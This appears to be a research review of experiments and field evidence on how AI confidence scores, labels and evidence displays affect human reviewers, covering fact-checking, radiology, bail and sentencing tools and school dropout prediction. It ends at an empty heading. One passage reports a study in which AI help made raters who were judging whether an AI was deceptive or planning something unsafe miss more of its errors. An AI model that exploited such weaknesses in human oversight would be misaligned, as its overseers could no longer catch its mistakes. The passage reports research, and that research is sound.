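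A less accurate AI is different from a coarser report by the same AI. The 85% AI could make only two possible recommendations, so without adding random errors, the only coarser report would have been no recommendation at all. Lowering its accuracy to 75% would require reversing one recommendation in seven at random (6/7 × 0.85 + 1/7 × 0.15 = 0.75), which labels don't do. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that less certain advice makes people slow down, but it did not test labels.

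### Showing radiologists the AI's probability

Radiologists often have information the AI lacks, because they can read the patient's history as well as the scan. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists could combine that information with an AI's probabilities. Two of the researchers later worked on the fact-checking experiment. The figures here come from the paper's August 2026 revision (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

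In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average came no closer to the specialists' answer. The clinical history did reduce the average error, by 4%.

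The average combines effects in opposite directions. Seeing the AI's probability that a condition was present helped radiologists when that probability was very low, and hurt them when it was in the middle of the range. Seeing it also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and hurt those who would otherwise have been confident that the condition was absent.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

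log odds with the AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log odds without the AI

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its score changes the odds. An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1 and would allow for what the X-ray had already shown them when working out the AI's evidence. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own.

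Radiologists giving the AI too little weight could not by itself explain why its advice sometimes did harm. A radiologist who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, the new one is better given the evidence. However, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own can move them in the wrong direction.

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist's own reading implies a 40% probability of disease, and the AI shows 30%. Suppose also that the AI's estimate already reflects everything the radiologist saw, so the correct probability is 30%. Because 30% is above the 15% base rate, the radiologist treats it as further evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, their probability rises from 40% to about 47%, when it should fall to 30%.

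Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the kind of mistake this model predicts. The error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of readings | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

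Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel out, which is why the AI made no difference on average.

These weights are not directly comparable with the fact-checkers' weights of 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence, because the radiologists' 0.88 applies to the probability they stated without the AI, including any overconfidence in it, whereas the fact-checkers' 1.6 applies to what their evidence actually supported.

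The lack of a gain from showing the scores is compatible with a convex V, because the key assumption fails badly here. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays, and with so much overlap, V can underestimate how well people do without a score. If the assumption had held, a clearly convex V would have meant a gain, so finding none would have suggested that V was nearly straight over the range of scores, or had bumps.

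The researchers also calculated the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with the AI. Even if missing a disease was treated as extremely harmful, this division involved radiologists in only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. As in the earlier work on triage, the calculation uses readings by people who did not know the AI had selected their cases.

Later work has looked at which radiologists benefit from AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Yu and colleagues, which found that experience and unassisted accuracy do not reliably predict how much a radiologist gains. They also cite Martin (2026), who found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

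### Revealing advice only where it helps

If advice helps in some cases and hurts in others, a system could show it only where it helps. *Should I stay or should I show?* defines the value of revealing advice in a case as the reviewer's chance of error without the advice minus the chance of error with it. If reviewers would be wrong 30% of the time without the advice and 22% with it, the value is 8 percentage points.

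The designer can also set a budget, B, which is the largest share of cases in which the system may reveal advice. The best rule is:

reveal the advice if its value ≥ max(0, q)

Here q is the cut-off that a share B of cases reach or exceed. With a budget of 30%, the system reveals advice in the 30% of cases where the advice is most valuable. If the value is positive in only 20% of cases, the system reveals advice only in those cases and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

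Nobody can observe how the same person would have judged a case both with and without advice, so the researchers used data in which different people had judged each case under the two conditions. They trained models to predict the error rate under each condition from the case itself. They tested the rule on possibly fraudulent emails and on blurred or noisy images that people sorted into 16 categories.

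| Task | Never reveal | Always reveal | Learned rule, best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81% (budget of 30%) |
| Images | 77% | 85% | 86% (budget of 90%) |

The learned rule's advantage over the better of the two simple policies is small, at about four of the 200 test emails and two or three of the 240 test images. Choosing the best of nine budgets after seeing the results also inflates this advantage.

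On emails, a simpler rule that showed advice whenever a model was unsure about the case never did better than showing no advice. Advice does not necessarily help with a hard case.

The researchers then ran two user studies with 545 people, each judging 20 emails or images. The learned rule decided when to show advice to some participants, while others could ask for it on up to 6 or 14 items. On images, accuracy was 80% with the learned rule and 77% when people chose for themselves (p = 0.025). On emails, accuracy was about the same, at 82% and 83%.

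A possible reason is that people were less willing to follow advice they had not requested. On emails, they followed 85% of the advice that arrived automatically and 96% of the advice they had asked for. On images, the figures were 91% and 93%, which was not a significant difference. If participants had always followed the automatic advice on emails, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%.

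But people who ask for help are probably unsure and so more likely to accept the answer, while someone who receives advice automatically may already have a firm opinion. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people resist advice because it is unrequested. The user studies also had no groups that always or never saw advice, so they don't test whether showing it selectively works better than either.

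The email benchmark is a possible exception to convexity. Accuracy was three points higher when all advice was hidden. Hiding all advice merges every signal into one, and convexity rules out a gain from merging, even under the weaker assumption. However, three points is only about six emails. The advice was also a predicted category, never a probability, so the result doesn't show how participants would have used an exact score.

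### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An AI that has researched a question can share what it found without giving its conclusion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, tested different kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

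The raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of repeated attempts that reached the same verdict. Alone, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unassisted raters.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided these sentences and the AI decided the rest.

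The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the search results and selected quotations. None of the other displays significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence did significantly worse than those who saw the evidence (p = 0.043).

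The reason becomes clearer when the sentences are split by whether the AI's verdict was right:

- **No help.** Raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong.
- **Search results and quotations.** These figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could be chance.
- **Verdict and confidence.** Raters did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their odds of a right answer were about 30% lower.
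- **Everything, including reasoning, verdict and confidence.** Raters were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but their odds of a right answer were almost halved when it was wrong.

The confidence figure itself is hard to blame for the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Raters saw the figure as a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)", and it added little to the verdict because it ranged only from 50% to 62% on these 280 sentences. The drop was significant with the verdict and confidence (p = 0.042) and not with the verdict alone (p > 0.054), but this difference is too small to show that the figure did any harm.

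The result is consistent with the fact-checking experiment, in which showing scores added almost nothing once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about. But it does not test whether V is convex, because quotations give a reviewer more information about the case and so can raise the whole curve, whereas a score only determines which point on the curve applies.

In a later round, the evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters with no help. By then the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may also have affected one of the study's main results. Combining the AI with evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy, two points more than combining it with unassisted raters, but practice may explain some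 of that gain because some of the assisted raters had taken part in earlier rounds.

People can still rely too much on an AI when its confidence is hidden. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was being deceptive or planning something unsafe. One form of help listed up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence figures. Another split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the AI was confident about.

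| Help | Accuracy overall | When the AI was wrong, without help | When the AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – | – |
| List of answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop in corrections. The two forms of help also used different AI models.

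### Whether to reveal, how finely and in which cases

These experiments mostly address whether to reveal the AI's output, or in which cases. Answering those questions doesn't determine how fine the display should be. In an invented example, an AI gives scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. Reviewers are right 60% of the time at 0.5, 64% at 0.7, 80% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9.

| Display | Average accuracy |
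|---|---|
| Nothing (implies 0.7) | 64% |
| Exact scores | 69% |
| 0.5 shown exactly, one label for 0.7 and 0.9 (implies 0.8) | 73% |

An experiment that compared only the first two displays would correctly find that exact scores work better than showing nothing, but the designer might then adopt exact scores and miss the better display. Similarly, if exact scores did worse than showing nothing, a label might still do better than both.

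Choosing which confidence scores to show can be equivalent to choosing how precisely to show them. Suppose the system shows scores of 0.7 and 0.9 but shows nothing when the score is 0.5. Reviewers who know this rule can infer that a missing score means 0.5, so they have the same information as with exact scores, and accuracy should again be 69%. Reviewers who don't know the rule may treat a missing score as uninformative and assume 0.7.

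Withholding advice becomes a separate decision when the system uses something other than the score, such as the text of an email, to predict where advice will help. The method in *Should I stay or should I show?* assumes that a reviewer's answer depends only on what the system reveals in that case, so it leaves out what experienced users might learn from seeing no advice. A designer who wants to withhold advice selectively should therefore test the rule on people who know how it works.

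## Experiments on numbers, words and colours as displays of confidence

Neither the fact-checking experiment nor the lending experiment tested the assumption that a label's wording doesn't affect accuracy. Other experiments varied the format, but most changed something else at the same time.

Misreading a display does harm only if it changes a decision. Suppose a label implies a 0.81 probability of "true", and a reviewer's own search, which is right 70% of the time, points to "false". The odds of "true" are then 0.81/0.19 × 3/7, or about 1.8, so the reviewer should side with the AI. A reviewer who takes the label to mean 0.65 gets odds of about 0.8 and answers "false". For items with this label, that reviewer always follows the search and is right 70% of the time, whereas siding with the AI would be right 81% of the time.

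If the same reviewer took the label to mean 0.99, their accuracy would not change, because any reading above 0.70 leads to the same answer. But a reviewer whose search is right 90% of the time would lose nine percentage points of accuracy by reading the label that way. That reviewer should trust the search over a label that implies 0.81, but will follow the AI if they take the label to mean 0.99.

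### A decimal or a traffic light

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared numbers and colours directly. Their 104 participants played customer service agents at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, participants chose one of eight prepared replies, which a simulated AI had ranked by how well they fitted the email. Next to each reply, 53 participants saw a decimal and 51 saw a coloured light. The researchers told everyone that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

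Over all ten emails, participants chose the right reply 92.5% of the time with decimals and 91.0% with lights. The researchers tested each email separately and found significant differences for three:

| Email | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 80% | 0.012 |
| 6 | 96% | 84% | 0.039 |
| 9 | 66% | 88% | 0.007 |

With this many tests, some low p-values are likely to arise by chance. The simplest correction would require a p-value of about 0.005, which none of the three reaches.

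The paper is inconsistent about which emails the AI got wrong, but the scores it describes suggest they were 6 and 9. For email 6, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24. Participants with lights saw yellow for the wrong reply and red for the right one, and the red may have put some of them off the right reply. For email 9, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43. Both lights were yellow, so participants with lights had to choose between the two replies themselves, and more of them chose correctly.

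Coarseness alone could explain the result for email 9, since any display that merged 0.57 with 0.43 would have hidden that the AI scored the wrong answer higher. The experiment changed the format and the precision together, so it can't show which mattered. A third group that saw one decimal for each colour would have separated the two effects.

The lights did not make the task feel easier. On a task-load scale from 0 to 100, participants averaged 32 with lights and 27 with decimals, which was not a significant difference. Markus and colleagues suggest that choosing between two yellow lights may itself be a burden.

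### Changing the picture or the precision

The way uncertainty is drawn seems to matter little when the precision stays roughly the same. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave 445 people tasks such as predicting whether a student would pass a class. People who saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction were slightly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty as a single estimate or a distribution, drawn with either a needle or dots. Neither choice had a significant effect on accuracy or speed.

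Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to calibrate the uncertainty they showed, which a working system can't do for new cases. None of their four formats was a coarse label.

In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) varied how coarsely they displayed an AI's uncertainty about whether patients would progress towards Alzheimer's disease. One display marked uncertainty only as high or low. The other also showed it through the vividness of the colours. The 37 participants in the first study, mostly graduate students, rated their confidence in their decisions at 8.7 out of 10 with the coarse display and 6.8 with the finer one. But they rated the AI as more reliable with the finer display.

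Ten experts in a second study were also more confident with the coarse display. They judged each patient once with each display, without knowing that the cases repeated, and gave different answers in about a third of the comparisons. Some of them might have changed their answers even with the same display both times, but the study did not check this. Reyes and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were right, so the extra confidence may have been unjustified.

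In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, an interview study about a suicide-risk tool, 11 of the clinicians (73%) preferred percentages to categories. They also wanted clearer guidance on how to interpret the percentages.

### What people take probability words to mean

One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. If the cut-off for a decision lies between those readings, two reviewers with the same evidence and label may decide differently.

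People also tend to read these words as closer to the middle of the scale than the writer intended. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. For a reviewer with an AI, this would have the same effect as under-response. A curve measured with exact scores would not include this effect, so it could overestimate accuracy with verbal labels.

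Printing a number next to the word helps people interpret it as intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) asked 924 people what phrases such as "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, meant in US intelligence reports. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. An answer of 1–15%, for example, shares 10 of the 19 percentage points covered by the two ranges together, an overlap of 53%.

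The average overlap between the ranges people gave and the official range was 32% when they saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a pop-up or a linked table helped much less. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study of climate reports in which people opened such a table only one time in eight. A designer who uses the label "likely true" should therefore print "81%" beside it, although even people who saw the official range often gave a different one.

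Opposite words are not always equally strong. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that combines 20 studies of human readers. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, but equally strong opposites would add up to 100%. A designer who uses these words for scores of 0.8 and 0.2 can't assume that reviewers will read the two labels as equally strong.

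The paper's main purpose was to test how 19 language models interpret such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading because some people take the word to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about 50%.

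These differences matter if a language model chooses its own words to describe its confidence. A designer can avoid the problem by calibrating the model's score and having ordinary software turn it into one of three fixed labels.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that participants followed an AI more often when they could see that its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, they trusted it about equally at every level of confidence.

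The benefit of calibration is less clear. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that showing people calibrated scores instead of raw ones did not significantly improve how they relied on an AI. Presenting the calibrated scores as frequencies, such as eight in ten, may have helped.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a clearer effect. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The three groups differed only in the AI's average stated confidence.

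| Average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | Participants who recognised the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (right on average) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration. They accepted bad advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also rejected good advice more often, so their results did not improve overall. Fixing a badly calibrated score may therefore work better than warning people about it.

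Overconfidence did harm in the study by Li and colleagues, who simply raised the AI's average confidence. Exaggeration had raised accuracy in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, but they had tuned it to a model of how people responded to advice.

Verbal labels can mislead people too. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The AI's confidence was shown only as "high", "medium" or "low". The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The gain was only two points where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

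Fregosi and colleagues call these two kinds of puzzle calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration usually describes an AI's confidence across many cases. A calibrated AI that gives a confidence of 0.8 is wrong a fifth of the time, and this study would class each of those errors as miscalibrated. The 18-point gap therefore shows how much it matters whether confidence is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong on a particular puzzle. Better calibration makes confident errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. All participants saw the same advice on the same puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

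Over the whole session, the labels were of little use, correctly indicating whether the AI was right on only eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence. Participants still relied on them heavily. When the AI was right but its confidence was low, people whose first answer was wrong more often finished with a wrong answer than switched to the AI's. When the AI was right and its confidence was high, they more often switched.

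The researchers chose words partly because people disagree about whether a figure such as 75% is high or medium. This is as much a problem for labels, because the designer has to choose which scores count as "high" and the reviewer has to guess which ones the designer chose.

### Learning what a score means

With enough feedback, people can learn to interpret a miscalibrated score, as Li and Steyvers found when they asked participants to judge an AI's answers from its stated confidence alone. They also modelled how people translated the stated confidence into a belief about whether the AI was right:

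log odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Someone who took every figure at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. At the start, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, people take a stated 90% almost literally, as 89%. When the stated confidence is low, they expect the AI to be right more often than the figure indicates, treating 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%.

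After 50 trials, w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in three of the four groups, which means that people were treating small differences in confidence as large differences in accuracy. They were right to do so, because even the "standard" AI was far from calibrated. Given how the researchers generated its scores, it was right more than 99% of the time when it reported 70% confidence. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to stretch and shift a scale, but it does not measure how well they use a calibrated score from the start.

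Labels might be easier to learn than figures because people would see each one more often. In 50 trials, each of 11 possible figures appears fewer than five times on average, while each of three labels would appear about 17 times. But people seem to learn a rule for the whole scale, so they may not need many examples of each figure. The experiment had no group that saw labels, so it can't show whether they are easier to learn.

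### Confident accusations of lying

People may resist a confident score more when it supports an unwelcome answer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. A simulated lie detector's verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (a lie) to 50 (the truth), and participants answered on an identical slider. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

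On average, participants placed their own sliders 19 points closer to "truth" when the verdict was "lie", but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it was "truth". The gap was largest for confident "lie" verdicts.

A larger gap between the detector's score and a participant's answer does not mean that confidence backfired, because the participant may still have moved toward the detector's verdict. Suppose the detector shows −5 and a participant answers 5, a gap of 10 points. If the detector shows −45 and the participant answers −15, the gap is 30 points, but the participant has become more suspicious. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered near the middle would also be furthest from its most confident verdicts. The gap grew with confidence only for accusations, which is better evidence of resistance and fits people's general tendency to believe what others tell them.

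Some scepticism about the confidence was justified, because Loconte and colleagues assigned it at random. The detector was right no more often when it was very confident than when it was undecided. But participants with the better detector also lost useful information, achieving an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone.

The theory can allow for this kind of resistance, since the accuracy curve doesn't have to be symmetrical. But symmetrical cut-offs could be a mistake in tasks where one answer accuses somebody. If reviewers resist a label that means "probably lying", they may follow it only if it is reserved for very confident verdicts.

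### When a calibrated score fits badly with what people believe

Even a calibrated score that people read correctly can mislead them. Suppose an AI gives a score of 0.6 to a group of statements, half of them well written and half clumsy. Good writing raises both the AI's score and the reviewer's confidence in a statement, but doesn't make it more likely to be true. In this group, 80% of the clumsy statements are true and only 40% of the well-written ones. The score is calibrated because 60% of the whole group is true, but reviewers will tend to put more trust in the well-written statements, which are true less often.

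| Rule for these statements | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answer "true" to all of them | 60% |
| Answer "true" only to the well-written ones | 30% |
| Answer "true" only to the clumsy ones | 70% |

Under the best rule, the reviewer answers "true" to the statements that seem less believable and "false" to the others. Reviewers who sensibly become more willing to answer "true" as their own confidence rises will never follow this rule, so they can't do better than 60%.

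Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure the problem by comparing pairs of cases. In their formula, a is the AI's confidence that the answer is "true" and h is the person's own:

alignment error = the largest value of Pr(true | a, h) − Pr(true | a′, h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

The error is positive if one case is more likely to be true than another, even though both the AI and the person are at least as confident in the other. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The error can't be positive if the person's evidence is independent of the AI's given the truth, and the person is more confident when that evidence is stronger. Overlapping evidence can therefore also cause problems through poor alignment.

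The researchers tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers controlled which cards players saw. In the group with the worst alignment, players saw too few red cards when the pile held more red cards than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it held fewer.

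When a player's first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Alignment may not explain all of this difference, because the groups also saw different samples of cards.

In a fairer comparison, the researchers kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI's scores separately for different levels of the players' own confidence, using data from earlier players. This reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best guess only about two percentage points more often.

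Coarse labels don't remove the problem. A label that covers both the well-written and the clumsy statements still implies 0.6, and the reviewer's confidence still points the wrong way. To correct this, a designer would have to ask for the reviewer's opinion first and take it into account when choosing the label.

### What each experiment varied

None of these experiments compared the decisions of people shown three probabilities as numbers with those of people shown the same three as words or colours. That comparison would most directly test whether wording matters.

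| Experiment | What varied | What it suggests about three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Markus and colleagues | Coarseness and colour together | Little overall difference from decimals, with opposite effects in single cases |
| Reyes and colleagues | Coarseness and colour together | Coarse displays can make people more confident, with unknown effects on accuracy |
| Marusich and colleagues | Style of picture and detail about uncertainty | The choice of graphic may matter little, but no format was a coarse label |
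| Wintle and colleagues | Words with or without numbers | A verbal label should have its number printed beside it |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Whether a verbal label matched the AI's correctness | People rely on labels even when they are poor guides |
| Li and colleagues | Calibration of percentages | The scores behind the labels probably need calibrating too |
| Li and Steyvers | Calibration of percentages | Feedback may teach people what a label means, but this is untested |
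| Loconte and colleagues | The AI's accuracy, confidence and verdict | People may resist one of the two outer labels more than the other |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | Fit between the AI's confidence and the player's | Calibrated labels can mislead in the same way as calibrated scores |

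## Observation: systems already in use that show categories

Courts, schools and hospitals have used coarse labels for years. But no known evaluation of a deployed system has randomly assigned reviewers to see either the exact score or a label, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did in their lending experiment, so field evidence can't show which display works better. It does show how people use labels under legal duties, limited budgets and public blame, which the experiments left out.

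Four systems have relatively careful evaluations. The two court tools add up points on a checklist, while the other two use machine learning.

| System | What the reviewer sees | Who chose the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail decisions, 2011–2013 | Low, moderate or high risk | The state, whose legislature also tied a recommendation to two of the labels |
| Virginia sentencing, from 2002 | A ticked box for low-risk offenders, with the score on a later page | The sentencing commission, to meet the legislature's target |
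| Wisconsin schools, 2012–2023 | Green, yellow or red, plus a score | The education department, to balance the size of the groups |
| German breast screening, 2021–2023 | "Normal", no mark, or an alert | The software's developers, to mark about 60% of scans as normal and flag about 1.5% |

### Cut-offs set by policy

Kentucky used 12 questions, listed in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), to score each defendant from 0 to 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Court officers told the judge by phone whether the defendant was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the score.

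In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that 90% of cases fell into those two groups, although judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered scores only up to 3 points instead of 13. The same scores could have supported either cut-off, and the legislature was responding to a growing prison and jail population.

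Virginia's legislature wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to free beds for violent offenders serving longer sentences. The sentencing commission set the risk-score cut-off to select the 25% with the lowest risk (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). For these offenders, a ticked box on the cover page recommends an alternative punishment. Judges can find the exact score on the later pages, but it only ranks offenders and doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

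Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools received a list of students with green, yellow or red next to each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) explains how the colours were assigned. The state's education department set a cut-off of 0.785, and the system allowed a margin of error of about 0.03 on either side of a student's score. A student got red if the whole range lay below the cut-off (a score below about 0.755), green if it all lay above (a score above about 0.815), and yellow otherwise. About 11% of students were red, 6% yellow and 83% green.

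So the width of the yellow band depended on the model's margin of error. According to the theory, a middle label should cover the scores at which reviewers' own evidence can change the answer, and that range could be much wider.

A cut-off set by capacity can still be sensible. A school with time to help 50 students needs to know which 50 are at greatest risk, even if a different cut-off would be more accurate. But the label is then a poor guide to the probability behind it. In Wisconsin, almost 70% of the students labelled "high risk" graduated on time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in courts, notes that very few validation studies report calibration, so a judge who hears "moderate risk" may be unable to find out what probability it implies.

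### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Students with red labels were at greater risk to begin with than students with yellow ones, so their lower graduation rate doesn't show that the red label harms them. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. Students who score 0.754 and 0.756 have nearly the same predicted risk, but the first gets a red label and the second a yellow one. Researchers fit a line to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. If nothing else changes there, the gap is the effect of the label.

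| Cut-off | What changed there | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, moderate instead of high, before the law | Label | 6.5 points more release without money bail |
| Kentucky, moderate instead of high, after the law | Label and recommendation | 12.7 points more |
| Kentucky, low instead of moderate, after the law | Label | 9.9 points more |
| Virginia, box ticked | Label and recommendation | 6 points less incarceration |
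| Wisconsin, red instead of yellow | Label and priority for help | 4.8 points more graduation (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6) |
| Wisconsin, yellow instead of green | Label and priority for help | 2.2 points more graduation (−2.7 to 7.1) |

Albright uses the first two rows, which differ by 6.2 points, to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the label. Some judges may not have heard the labels before the law made them compulsory, and allowing for this puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is large compared with the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off whom judges released without money bail. About 60% of defendants just above the cut-off had a prior felony conviction, compared with 40% just below, but this difference was nearly the same before and after the law, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

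Comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk comes closer to testing the label alone, since both labels carried the same recommendation. But the two groups may also differ in other ways. Being charged while another case was pending added seven points, enough on its own to make a defendant at least moderate risk.

A researcher can't tell from a jump at the cut-off whether showing the full score would have worked better. Suppose judges release 60% of defendants who just qualify as low risk and 50% of those who just miss. If judges saw the exact scores, they might release 55% of both groups, or 40%, or 70%. All of these are compatible with the jump. To say which outcome was best, the researcher would also need to know which defendants should have been released.

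The estimate also applies only near the cut-off, but a label affects every case it covers. In Kentucky, judges were about as lenient with defendants who had 13 points as with those who had 6. Judges who knew the points might have treated these defendants differently, for better or worse.

### Labels that come with a duty or an excuse

Kentucky's law seems to have worked partly in a way that the theory leaves out, because in the theory a label matters only for the probability it implies. Albright looked at defendants who had no points and faced only misdemeanour charges. Judges would have known that these people were low risk without any label, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

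Albright's explanation is that judges expected less blame if a released defendant went on to offend, because they could say they had followed the legislature's recommendation. This is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a judge who fears going against the AI. The data fit the explanation but don't prove it, since judges may have felt obliged to do what the legislature asked.

In Virginia, the label also changed what judges had to justify. They must explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but an alternative punishment counts as within the guidelines when the low-risk box is ticked. The six-point fall in incarceration therefore combines the effect of learning that an offender is low risk with the effect of not having to write a justification.

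Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders shows that the effect at a cut-off can be a misleading guide to the effect of the whole system. Its labels could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Offenders just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below it, but average sentences fell after the state adopted the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient.

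Wisconsin's labels came with much weaker instructions. The department advised but did not require schools to deal with students labelled red first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. The estimated gain of 4.8 points is therefore the average effect of whatever followed a red label, which might have been tutoring, counselling or nothing. The estimate is also very uncertain, because only 1,888 students were close enough to the red cut-off to be included in it.

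Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by the characteristics of their school and district would have raised graduation rates about as much as choosing them by individual scores. They assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If so, finer distinctions among the students at risk have little value, whether a school sees them as scores or colours.

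### Which recommendations judges override

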